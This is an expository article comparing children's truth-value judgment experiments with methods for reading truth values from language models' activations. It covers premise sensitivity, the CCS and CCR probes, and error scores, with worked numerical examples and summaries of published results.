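Without the labels, a reader couldn't be sure that both sentences were about the same children. When Schouten and colleagues want a premise that has no bearing on the hypothesis, they take a description from another pair in the dataset and attribute it to picture B. If they attributed it to picture A, it might still count against the hypothesis, since a picture of a man repairing a roof, for example, is less likely to also show wet children.

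Poliak and colleagues showed in 2018 that a model can partly predict SNLI's labels from the hypothesis alone, because of statistical patterns in how people wrote the sentences. Without the premise, it should do no better than chance. A child can likewise pick the right picture for "The music was heard by John" without knowing the passive, because music can't hear. As in studies with children, the researcher can keep the hypothesis the same, change the premise, and see whether the score changes, instead of counting correct answers.

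### Why "is incorrect" and not "not"

Calling the description "Four children are playing in some water" incorrect leaves open what is wrong with it, which could be the number of children. Schouten and colleagues avoid the negated sentence, "Four children are not playing in some water", because it still suggests that there are four children, who are doing something else. Linguists call such a suggestion a *presupposition*. If the picture shows three children, both the description and its negation seem wrong.

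The phrase "saying that ... is incorrect" also avoids an ambiguity. "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" can mean either that no horse jumped over it or that not all of them did. "Saying that every horse jumped over the fence is incorrect" has only the second meaning, because "incorrect" applies to the whole claim.

But this makes the test sentence more complicated. Kermit's remark was about a lion, while the model's test sentence is about whether an answer is correct. Half of the hypotheses are also negative, and some of those are true, such as "Answering the question with '(B) June' is incorrect." True negative sentences were hard for Wason's adults and for the younger children in Toronto. A language model needn't have the same difficulty, but if a probe gives such a sentence a low score, the reason may be the word "incorrect" rather than anything about New York.

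### Reading about a situation instead of seeing it

A child can watch the lion steal the chickens, but a text-only model has only assertions to go on, and some of them are false. A prompt containing the claim that it is incorrect to place December in New York's winter conflicts with much of the model's training text.

The right judgment would then be unclear. Schouten and colleagues point out that a reader might take the premise as the start of an imaginary scenario and conclude that December days in New York aren't the shortest, or might decide that the premise is a mistake and still believe that they are the shortest. They call the first a *conditional belief*, because it takes the premise for granted, and the second a *marginal belief*, because it depends on the reader's own estimate of whether the premise is true. They accept both as reasonable. A *prior belief*, by contrast, ignores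 the context.

The closest task for children is therefore Mascaro and Morin's hiding game, in which the children can't see the coin and have to decide whose word to accept. Like a denied premise, the game includes one claim and a second claim that the first is false. But a child in the game has no independent idea where the coin is, whereas the facts about winter often appear in the model's training data.

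A denied premise may also leave the hypothesis undecided. If there aren't four children playing in water, there could be three, all of them wet, or no children at all. With only two boxes, a child who knows that a claim about the coin's location is false can infer that it is in the other box, but a false description of a picture leaves many possibilities open. Such items may have no correct answer, so Schouten and colleagues instead check whether the denial moves the probability in a reasonable direction.

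Using a model that accepts pictures would remove part of this difference. SNLI's sentences describe actual pictures, so an experimenter could replace the premise with the picture of the children and ask whether the children are wet. This would be close to the version of the task in which a child looks at a picture and answers yes or no. As with children, a wrong judgment could come from misreading the picture, so the experimenter would need control questions to check for this.

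### What the test takes for granted

In the child's version, the experimenter assumes the child has a notion of truth and uses it to find out what a sentence means to her. Schouten and colleagues instead assume that the model processes the meaning of "The children are wet" correctly, and ask whether its activations track the sentence's truth as the context changes. They say this approach assumes that the model has some internal estimate of how likely a sentence is to be true, and that a probe can approximately recover it.

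Davidson's problem of two unknowns recurs in a different form. When a probe's score for "The children are wet" fails to rise after the premise about the water, the model may not have treated the premise as true, or it may not have connected playing in water with getting wet. Schouten and colleagues mention both explanations for inconsistencies in what language models write. They leave for future work a separate probe for whether one sentence follows from another.

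Their choice suits their purpose, because sentences about wet children and winter in New York are so simple that parsing failures are unlikely to explain most errors. But such simple items can reveal little about grammar, since none of them is true under one rule for interpreting sentences and false under another, a property Gordon considered crucial.

### Could the test still measure grammar?

A researcher could restore that feature by writing text stories for Crain and McKee's sentences. The following conversion is only an illustration, and its predictions are not experimental results.

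The first test sentence is "When he stole the chickens, the lion was inside the box." In one story, the lion climbs into the box, reaches out and steals the chickens while the Smurf stands nearby. In the other, the lion sits in the box while the Smurf steals the chickens.

The second test sentence is "He ate the hamburger when the Smurf was inside the fence." In one story, the Smurf eats the hamburger inside the fence, while the lion stands outside and eats nothing. In the other, the Smurf goes inside the fence and eats nothing, while the lion eats the hamburger outside. The stories should use no pronouns, because otherwise the model would need the grammar being tested to understand the situation.

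A subject who accepts a sentence whenever she can find a true reading would judge as follows.

| Test sentence | Who did it in the story | Principle C | Word-order rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When he stole the chickens, the lion was inside the box | The lion | True | False | True |
| When he stole the chickens, the lion was inside the box | The Smurf | True | True | True |
| He ate the hamburger when the Smurf was inside the fence | The Smurf | False | False | True |
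| He ate the hamburger when the Smurf was inside the fence | The lion | True | True | True |

The extra stories matter because a probe might give a low score to any sentence that starts with an unexplained "he". If the model's processing follows Principle C, the score for the hamburger sentence should be low when the Smurf eats and high when the lion eats. The two stories can use nearly the same words, so a model that only matched words between sentence and story would produce similar scores for both. The set also needs stories that make each sentence false under every rule, such as one where the lion has left the box before anyone steals anything. Without them, a model with no rule would be indistinguishable from a probe that scores every sentence as true.

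Even so, the conversion loses the child's search for a true reading before she says no, which the original task depends on. We have no reason to assume that a probe's score reflects such a search. It may follow the most likely reading instead. Suppose a model allows "he" to refer to the lion in the first sentence but treats the Smurf as slightly more likely. The score could then be low when the lion steals the chickens and high when the Smurf does, as the word-order rule predicts. Tavakolian's act-out study had the same problem.

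The researcher should also write new sentences, because the ones about the lion and the Smurf appear in published work on children's grammar, with an asterisk on the one that adults reject, and the model may have been trained on that text. The researcher should train the probe to separate true from false on sentences without pronouns. If the probe were trained on examples labeled according to Principle C, it might learn the pattern from the labels, and its success would show little about the model.

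### Asking for the judgment in words

Other researchers have tested models' interpretations of sentences without using probes. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (2024), Kamath and colleagues compared people with several models, including versions of GPT and Llama 2, on sentences with the same kind of ambiguity as "Every horse didn't jump." Some models' choices matched people's preferred reading more than 90% of the time. But this test, like picture choice, doesn't show whether the model would also accept the sentence in a situation that fits only the other reading.

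A model's answer to a question also depends on how well it handles the way the question is posed. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed this idea from developmental psychology. A *task demand* is a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, for example, presenting the problems as short stories adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Task demands hurt young children's performance more than older children's, and Hu and Frank asked whether the same is true of less capable models.

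Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. One of their tests was of grammaticality, though none was a truth-value judgment. It used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, they gave the model both sentences and asked which was "more grammatically correct in English". The model had to answer 1 or 2, and they ran each pair in both orders, so a preference for one number wouldn't help. In the less demanding version, they asked no question and just checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

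Models generally did better without the question, and the gap was larger for smaller models. On the grammaticality test, the Pythia and OLMo models were no better than chance when Hu and Frank asked them the question, but did better on the direct comparison. A researcher who used only the question might have concluded that these models couldn't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

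Hu and Frank found the same thing in a word-prediction test. They measured the probability that a model gave to the last word of a passage, first with the passage alone and then with a prompt asking which word was most likely to come next. These models were trained to predict words, so the question only made the task harder. They also tested one OLMo model at ten points in its training. The model predicted words well early on when measured directly, but its performance with the question caught up more gradually.

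The evidence for a link between model size and the gap varied by task. The link was barely statistically significant for grammaticality (*p* = 0.046). It was clearer for word prediction and for a test of number patterns, whose easier version let the model choose among given answers instead of writing its own. It wasn't significant for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Larger models were strongly biased toward that answer, so extra capacity didn't always help. Hu and Frank used a single wording for each question, but they cite earlier work by Hu and Roger Levy that found a similar pattern with several wordings, in English and Chinese.

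Models can also share the bias towards yes that worries researchers who test children. Dentella, Günther and Leivada, whose materials Hu and Frank used for some of their sentence pairs, reported in 2023 that the judgments of three language models were often wrong, changed from one time to the next, and leaned towards yes. If a model's answer to most questions is yes, its "yes" to the sentence about the lion is no better evidence than a cookie given by a child who tends to agree.

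### When words and activations disagree

Hu and Frank's easier method doesn't carry over directly to truth. A model should usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, but it needn't give a true sentence a higher probability than a false one. People write many false sentences, and after a prompt full of mistakes, another mistake is likely. So a model might produce a false sentence because it fits the preceding text, even if the model's activations contain information that separates true sentences from false ones. Schouten and colleagues cite work by Burns and colleagues in which probes often did better than the models' own answers, even when the prompts were misleading.

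They also compared probes with the model's own word probabilities in their own experiment. On the picture items, the smaller Llama 2 model was 62% accurate using its word probabilities, while the best probe was 95% accurate. For the larger model, the figures were 87% and 98%. The gap on the science items also shrank, from 16 percentage points for the smaller model to 10 for the larger. Hu and Frank would expect the gap to shrink as models grow, but they measured such gaps in *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale, the gap for the science items barely changed, from roughly 1.8 to roughly 1.9. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

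The comparison also favors the probes, because the best ones were trained on sentences labeled true or false and the figures are for whichever layer worked best. One probe trained without labels, on items without premises, reached only 57% on the picture items with the smaller model, worse than the model's own words. So when the activations and the model's words disagree, a researcher can't assume that the activations are the better guide.

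The main reason to read a model's activations is that the model doesn't have to put a judgment into words. It doesn't even have to choose a response, as a child does when deciding whether to give the puppet a cookie. In Schouten and colleagues' items, though, the model still has to process "is correct" or "is incorrect" before the probe reads the activation at the period that follows.

Researchers must also choose where in the text to read the model's activations, a decision with no counterpart in the child's version. A reading at the period that ends the hypothesis comes after the model has processed all of it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which compares how the activations for true and false statements change when a model gets relevant or random context, takes its readings at the first token position only. It acknowledges that the relevant information may be spread over several tokens,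 so a reading at one position would miss some of it.

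## How is a truth value read from a model's activations?

A probe turns thousands of numbers into one probability. Schouten and colleagues did this in four steps, which they repeated for every layer of the model.

1. They ran two versions of each sentence through the model, one ending in "is correct" and one in "is incorrect".
2. They saved the activation at the period that follows. In the formulas below, x⁺ is the activation for the "correct" version and x⁻ the activation for the "incorrect" version.
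3. They averaged all the activations in the training set and subtracted this average from each one.
4. They computed p(x) = σ(x · θ), the probability that the sentence is true.

Here θ is the *truth direction*, a list of numbers as long as the activation x. The dot product x · θ multiplies each number in x by the matching number in θ and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts this total to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and higher totals give higher probabilities.

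In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used an experiment to find where to look for a truth value in Llama 2's activations. They gave the model a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. Then they replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". As one would expect, activations at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt made a difference. Activations at the end of the statement, including the period, also did.

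### Four made-up activations

The methods differ in how they find θ. An example with two numbers per activation is enough to show the difference. Suppose a model produced these activations for the question about the shortest days in New York.

| Sentence | Truth value | Activation | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering with "December" is correct | True | (7, 3) | (3, 1) |
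| Answering with "December" is incorrect | False | (3, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Answering with "June" is correct | False | (1, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Answering with "June" is incorrect | True | (5, 1) | (1, −1) |

The average is (4, 2). In the last column, truth adds 2 to the first number and falsehood subtracts 2. December adds 1 to both numbers and June subtracts 1 from both, but a researcher would see only the totals.

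### Finding the direction with labels

*Mass-mean probing* is the simplest method and involves no minimization. The researcher averages the activations of the true sentences and subtracts the average of the false ones:

θ = mean(x for true sentences) − mean(x for false sentences)

In the example, this is (2, 0) − (−2, 0), or (4, 0). The length of θ affects how close the probabilities come to 0 or 1, but not which sentences count as true. Schouten and colleagues rescaled their probes to make the probabilities comparable. With θ shortened to (1, 0), the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.73. Schouten and colleagues average the two versions of each hypothesis, which here gives December a score of ½ (0.95 + 1 − 0.27), or 0.84, and June a score of 0.16.

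*Logistic regression* searches for the θ that makes the correct labels most probable. Schouten and colleagues apply it to the difference within each pair, x′ = x⁺ − x⁻, and minimize the average of

−[y ln σ(θ · x′) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(θ · x′))],

where y is 1 if the "correct" version is true and 0 if it is false. This penalty is small when the probe is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong. (Their paper prints the difference the other way round, which would make θ point towards falsehood.) The differences in the example are (4, 0) for December and (−4, 0) for June, so training pushes θ in the direction (1, 0), the same as mass-mean probing.

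Using differences helps because anything the two sentences share, such as the month, cancels out. Marks and Tegmark objected to logistic regression on single sentences because it can tilt θ to compensate for an unrelated feature. On these four activations, logistic regression would give the direction (1, −1), which separates true from false by the widest margin.

That direction, (1, −1), classifies all four sentences correctly, but it doesn't show how an activation changes with truth value. Adding (4, 0) to the activation for "December is incorrect" gives the activation for "December is correct", and no step along (1, −1) does that. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), Schouten and Bloem distinguish the best direction for classifying sentences from the best direction for changing how a model treats them. These directions are the same only if the model represents other features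 at right angles to truth.

### Finding it without labels

Both methods assume that the model's truth values agree with the labels people supplied. *Contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, avoids this assumption. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true or both be false. CCS needs only the pairs, and minimizes the average of

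[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. In the example, θ = (1, 0) gives the December pair probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, which add up to 1.22, so the term is about 0.05. With θ = (1, −1), the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the term is zero for both pairs.

But the consistency term is also zero for θ = (0, 0), which gives every sentence a probability of 0.5. This is the *degenerate solution*, a probe that is perfectly consistent but does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. The second part of the formula, the confidence term, penalizes this solution. The term is 0.25 for θ = (0, 0) and only about 0.01 for θ = (1, −1).

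CCS can't determine which end of the direction is "true", since (−1, 1) fits the example just as well as (1, −1). Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so none of their probes could score below 50%. The two members of a pair also differ in their last word, so a probe could satisfy both terms by detecting only whether that word is "correct" or "incorrect". Such a probe would be easy to spot, because it would judge every hypothesis true. To prevent such probes, Burns and colleagues subtracted a separate average for each ending, whereas Schouten and colleagues describe subtracting one average for both.

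Schouten and colleagues proposed a variant, *contrast-consistent reflection*, or CCR. It requires each member of a pair to be the other's mirror image, and minimizes the average of

‖x⁺ − Px⁻‖², where P = I − 2θθᵀ and θ has length 1.

The formula measures the squared distance from x⁺ to Px⁻, the reflection of x⁻ in a mirror at right angles to θ. For θ = (1, 0), the mirror reverses the sign of the first number, turning (−1, 1) into (1, 1). That point is 2 away from (3, 1), so the squared distance is 4. For θ along (1, −1), the mirror swaps the two numbers, and the squared distance is 8. The best θ is about (0.97, −0.23), with a squared distance of about 3.1. The June pair gives the same values, so on these data the CCR direction lies between the mass-mean direction and the one that the consistency term favors.

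### Why reflection avoids the degenerate solution

Multiplying out the formula for CCR gives

‖x⁺ − x⁻‖² + 4(θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻).

Only the second part depends on θ, and it is negative only if the two activations lie on opposite sides of the mirror. The degenerate solution makes both dot products zero, so the squared distance stays at 16 in the example.

Fixing the length of θ at 1 excludes (0, 0), but it doesn't exclude every θ that gives all four sentences a probability of 0.5. Suppose each activation had a third number that was the same for all four sentences. That number would be zero after subtracting the average, so θ = (0, 0, 1) would again give every sentence a probability of 0.5 and satisfy the consistency term perfectly. A mirror at right angles to this θ would leave x⁻ where it was, and the squared distance would still be 16. Schouten and Bloem point out that such directions are common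 in practice because researchers often have fewer training sentences than an activation has numbers.

They also tested whether CCS needs the confidence term for anything else. They fixed the length of θ, removed the directions in which the training data don't vary, and dropped the confidence term. On simple statements about cities, accuracy was 67%, compared with 99% for ordinary CCS. With the confidence term alone, accuracy was 98%.

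Their explanation is that the consistency term is also nearly zero along any direction in which the activations vary little, because all the probabilities are then close to 0.5. The confidence term pushes θ towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of these, since the researcher chose the pairs to differ in it, but it needn't be. Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should look for consistency relative to variation.

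### Thirty random starts

Schouten and colleagues started both label-free methods from a random θ and improved it in small steps, so the result could depend on the start. To check this, they ran each method from 30 random starts on the smaller Llama 2 model, using the science and picture items. After 1,000 steps, the CCR probes for a given layer and dataset all had the same accuracy. The CCS probes still differed, and the steps after the first 200 hadn't helped.

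Schouten and Bloem repeated the check for CCS on nine datasets, using one layer of the same model. On statements about cities, all 30 probes were 98% or 99% accurate. On the science items, they ranged from 48% to 94%, with a median of 93%. Most starts worked well, but a researcher who trained only one probe could have got a useless one and blamed the model. (Burns and colleagues had trained each probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss.)

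The made-up example suggests one reason for the variation. If θ is long, the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, so (4, 0) satisfies CCS almost as well as a multiple of (1, −1). Schouten and Bloem found that accuracy varied most on datasets whose pairs differed in more than one feature. They also showed how to calculate a solution directly, without a random start, using a method closely related to CCR. This method was 89% accurate on the science items.

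A stable method isn't necessarily an accurate one, though. Schouten and colleagues report these accuracies on science items with an affirmed premise, each from the layer that worked best:

| Model | Training items | Mass-mean | Logistic regression | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Without premises | 89% | 93% | 63% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | With premises | 89% | 96% | 87% |
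| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Without premises | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | With premises | 93% | 98% | 92% |

CCR did badly in only one of these conditions, when trained on the smaller model without premises. The labels helped much less with the larger model.

### History: the work of 2022 and 2023

Burns and colleagues wanted to recover correct answers from a model's activations even when its written output was false. They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the test datasets. For the other five, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Logistic regression, which they treated as an upper bound because it used labels, reached 83.7%.

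They then tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models weren't much affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80% to 71%, while CCS remained accurate on that model, at 84%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused the model, rather than the wrong answers. This weakens the evidence that CCS stays accurate when a model is misled. When they read the activations from the later part of the network, which produces the output, the accuracy of CCS also fell, by about as much as that of the model's own answers.

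Marks and Tegmark used much simpler sentences, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They wanted to know whether a direction found on one topic would work on another. For the two larger Llama 2 models (13 and 70 billion parameters), probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this result by comparing the published probes with a classifier given only the wording of the sentences. The probes were right 97% of the time, and the classifier was right 49% of the time.

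For this training, Marks and Tegmark had combined "larger than" sentences with "smaller than" sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that when they used only "larger than", the 13-billion-parameter model's probe was 7% accurate on "smaller than". Accuracy that far below chance means the probe had found something related to truth, but the relationship was reversed in the new sentences. It may have found whether the first number is bigger. The largest model's probe was 55% accurate.

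Marks and Tegmark also intervened in the model to test whether it used the direction. They gave it a few Spanish words with translations marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new translation to judge. When the new translation was false, they added θ to the activations at the end of the sentence and checked whether the model's answer changed. A score of 0 meant no effect, and a score of 1 meant that the model labeled the false translation "TRUE" as confidently as it did a correct one.

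In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the mass-mean direction scored 0.85, logistic regression 0.33 and CCS 0.31, although all three classified the translations about equally well. Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression used single sentences, so the tilt in the made-up example may partly explain its lower score. However, a mass-mean direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text, with no truth labels, still scored 0.70. True translations in this dataset are nearly always the more likely text, so the intervention can't fully separate truth from likelihood.

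### Are simple probes enough?

Other researchers had found that probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements with "not", and attributed this to the probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models were responsible. They compared mass-mean probing and logistic regression with a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap, and a small neural network, which isn't limited to a single direction. For each of eight Llama models, they trained all four probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

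On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the probes failed for every topic. They succeeded for four topics on the mid-sized models and for all six on the most capable model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with extra training to follow instructions. The choice of probe made almost no difference on the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes trained with labels are enough if the model represents truth consistently. In a control that replaced the trained weights with random ones, the probes performed at or only slightly above chance, so they weren't creating the direction.

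Bao and colleagues counted any result above chance as a success, which is a lenient standard, and they read only one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the choice of layer can reverse the result. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, probes trained on affirmative statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But up to about the tenth layer, the same probes labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. They handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

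Poulis and colleagues also found that simple probes had trouble with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, and one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations for the longer lists contained the information, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. A single simple probe is enough for plain facts in a capable model, but not for every kind of statement.

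These results are less of a problem for Schouten and colleagues, even though they used the smaller Llama 2 model. Their training pairs contain both affirmed and denied sentences, so the probe doesn't have to generalize from one kind to the other.

### Why a quiz is not a truth-value judgment task

High accuracy on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" shows that a probe can pick up facts the model learned in training. This is like giving a child a general-knowledge quiz, whereas in a truth-value judgment task the child has to answer based on the situation presented.

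A probe could be 99% accurate on sentences about cities while ignoring everything before the test sentence. Accuracy on single sentences can't reveal this, because each sentence has the same label on every trial. Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer, which may not exist if the premise is false. Schouten and colleagues therefore prioritize *coherence*, the degree to which the truth values of related sentences are logically consistent.

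Bao and colleagues came closer to a truth-value judgment task when they tested their probes on questions about a passage and on summaries of news articles. The probes had been trained only on simple facts but generally did better than chance. However, the researchers paired the same text with different answers or summaries, rather than the same answer or summary with different texts, so a probe could have been right about some answers without the text affecting its judgment.

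## Do the model's judgments follow the context as they should?

Schouten and colleagues change the premise before a hypothesis. How the probe's output should change depends on whether that output expresses a prior, a conditional or a marginal belief.

Take the hypothesis H, "In New York, days are shortest in December", and the premise Q, "December is during the winter for New York". Imagine a reader who gives H a probability of 0.80 when she sees it on its own. This is her prior belief, P(H).

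Now she reads that Q is incorrect. If she takes this for granted, she may lower the probability to 0.10, which is a conditional belief, P(H | Q is false). For a marginal belief, she has to weigh both possibilities. Suppose she is 95% sure that December is in winter, and would give H a probability of 0.90 if it is and 0.10 if it isn't. Her marginal belief is then

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

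This is the same whether the text affirms Q or denies it, because she relies on her own estimate of Q either way.

| Kind of belief | H alone | After "Q is correct" | After "Q is incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In probability theory, the weighted sum equals P(H), so a perfectly consistent reader would have said 0.86 from the start. This reader's marginal belief differs from her prior belief only because the premise reminded her that the season matters, which she had overlooked. Schouten and colleagues also allow for beliefs between conditional and marginal, such as those of a reader who leans towards trusting the text without quite taking it for granted.

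### The premise effect and the four error scores

The *premise effect*, or PE, is the change in the probe's probability for a hypothesis when an affirmed premise comes before it:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

Here p(h) is the probability for the hypothesis alone, and p(h; q⁺) is the probability after the affirmed premise. The premise effect should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if it contradicts it. Its average absolute value is the probe's *premise sensitivity*. A sensitivity near zero would suggest that the probe detects only prior beliefs.

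Schouten and colleagues then define four error scores. They write q̃ for a premise with scrambled letters, q′ for an unrelated premise and q⁻ for a denied one.

- E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|
- E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|
- E3 = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E1 and E2 measure how much an irrelevant premise, either gibberish or a sentence about something else, changes the probability. Ideally both are zero. A score of 1 means the irrelevant premise changed the probability as much as the real premise did.

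E3 measures departures from conditional belief. If a reader believes the text, "Q is correct" and "Q is incorrect" shouldn't shift her judgment in the same direction. E3 is zero when the two shift it in opposite directions or when the denial causes no shift. Otherwise, it is the size of the denial's effect as a fraction of the premise effect.

E4 measures departures from marginal belief. A reader who relies on her own opinion of Q should give H the same probability whichever version of the premise she reads, so any difference counts as an error.

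All four scores are divided by the premise effect, because otherwise a probe that hardly responded to any premise would look more consistent than one that responded strongly.

### Why E3 and E4 can't both be low

The imaginary reader can't have conditional and marginal beliefs at once if the premise matters to her, and the formulas reflect this. Let r be the effect of the denied premise as a fraction of the effect of the affirmed one:

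r = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE.

E3 is then r if r is positive and zero otherwise, while E4 is the distance between r and 1. There are three possibilities.

| Effect of the denied premise | r | E3 + E4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite to the affirmed premise | Below 0 | 0 + (1 − r), more than 1 |
| Same direction, but no larger | From 0 to 1 | r + (1 − r), exactly 1 |
| Same direction and larger | Above 1 | r + (r − 1), more than 1 |

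The sum can't fall below 1, which Schouten and colleagues treat as the best possible value. In their results, they highlight the probes with the lowest sum.

The sum of E3 and E4 can be high even when judgments follow the context perfectly. In Mascaro and Morin's hiding game, a child who knows nothing about the coin gives the white box a probability of 0.5. If she hears that the claim "The coin is in the white box" is true, the probability should rise to 1, and if she hears that it's false, it should drop to 0. Then r is −1, E3 is 0 and E4 is 2, so her perfect reasoning gets a total of 2, twice the supposed optimum. Schouten and colleagues describe a change in opposite directions as perfectly acceptable, so E3 and E4 are more informative separately than as a sum.

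When r is above 1, something has clearly gone wrong, because denying a premise that supports a hypothesis should never make the hypothesis more likely than affirming the premise would.

### Two worked cases

The smaller Llama 2 model provides an example of each kind of result. The first comes from a logistic regression probe trained on science items with premises, at layer 18. Its average probability is 0.50 for a hypothesis alone, 0.92 for a supported hypothesis after an affirmed premise and 0.60 after a denied one. Using these averages,

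- PE = 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42
- E3 = (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.42 = 0.24
- E4 = (0.92 − 0.60) / 0.42 = 0.76

Denying the premise removes about three quarters of its effect. The model's judgment is thus closer to a conditional belief than to a marginal one, though the denied premise still seems to support the hypothesis slightly.

The second is a logistic regression probe trained on picture items without premises, at layer 13. The three averages are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75.

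- PE = 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17
- E3 = (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.17 = 1.47
- E4 = (0.75 − 0.67) / 0.17 = 0.47

Here, the denied premise raises the probability more than the affirmed one, which neither conditional nor marginal belief would explain. It's as if someone became fairly confident that the children in a picture were wet after learning that they were playing in water, and even more confident after learning that this description was incorrect.

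The published scores for these probes are different, at 0.08 and 1.16 for the first and 0.89 and 1.13 for the second. Schouten and colleagues calculated the scores for each item and then took a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values. Averaging ratios generally gives a different result from dividing the averages.

The published E3 of 0.08 may also be low because the supported hypotheses started above the reported average. The results give only one average for hypotheses without a premise, apparently covering both supported and contradicted ones. On the science items, the supported hypotheses are the correct answers, so a model that knows some science should already give them more than 0.50. If their true starting average were 0.65, for example, a fall to 0.60 after a denied premise would be a change in the right direction, and E3 would be zero.

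Dividing by the premise effect can also produce very large scores. Suppose the model is nearly certain of an answer, so an affirmed premise raises its probability only from 0.90 to 0.92. If gibberish lowers it to 0.84, E1 is 0.06 / 0.02, or 3. With a premise effect of 0.40, the same change would give an E1 of only 0.15. If the premise has no effect, the score is undefined. Trimming removes the worst cases, but items with a small premise effect still tend to get large scores, even when the irrelevant premise barely changes the probability.

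### How the probes responded to premises

The logistic regression probe was trained on hypotheses without premises, yet it was 93% accurate on science items with an affirmed premise, compared with 80% for the model's own word probabilities. Its average score was 0.78 for supported hypotheses and 0.24 for contradicted ones. The direction it learned therefore reflected the premise as well as the model's prior beliefs.

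Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where a probe did better than chance but was unaffected by the premises, and found none. This suggests that the model doesn't store a judgment of the sentence alone separately from its judgment of the sentence in context.

The probes responded to irrelevant premises too. The next table shows the scores for the smaller Llama 2 model. Each range covers mass-mean probing, logistic regression and CCR, at both the most accurate layer and the layer with the lowest errors overall.

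| Items | Training | E1 (scrambled) | E2 (unrelated) | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Without premises | 0.68–1.04 | 0.79–1.22 | 0.20–0.99 | 0.62–1.36 |
| Science | With premises | 0.43–0.57 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.04–0.08 | 1.16–1.27 |
| Pictures | Without premises | 0.72–0.93 | 0.95–1.13 | 0.37–1.16 | 0.26–1.21 |
| Pictures | With premises | 0.38–0.47 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.44–0.68 | 0.35–0.61 |

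For probes trained without premises, a string of random letters changed the probability about as much as a relevant sentence did. Training with premises roughly halved this error, E1. Part of the improvement arises because E1 is calculated relative to the effect of real premises, which is larger for these probes. For logistic regression on the science items, the average premise effect on supported hypotheses rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which alone would have reduced E1 from 1.04 to about 0.69. E1 actually fell to 0.52, so the probe probably also responded less to the random letters.

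Some of the "unrelated" premises on the science items are relevant to the question. One question asks why heavy fog makes it hard to see a bright light, and the possible answers are that water vapor absorbs the light or that droplets scatter it. One supposedly irrelevant premise is "Clouds / dusts block visible light," which a sensible reader might take into account. That excuse doesn't apply to the picture items, where the unrelated premise describes a different picture, or to scrambled letters on any item.

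However, the comparison with no premise may exaggerate the problem. A scrambled premise adds a sentence ending in "correct" or "incorrect", and that ending might influence the probe regardless of the letters before it. Comparing a real premise with a scrambled one would show how much of the real premise's effect is due to its content.

The errors could come from the model or from the probes. Schouten and colleagues tried several probing methods in case one was flawed, but all of their probes look for a single direction in the same activations. The model's own word probabilities, which involve no probe, are better evidence that at least some of the errors come from the model. Their E1 and E2 were 0.96 and 0.90 on the science items and 0.89 and 0.88 on the picture items. Freda Shi and colleagues had also found in 2023, using only models' answers, that irrelevant context distracts language models.

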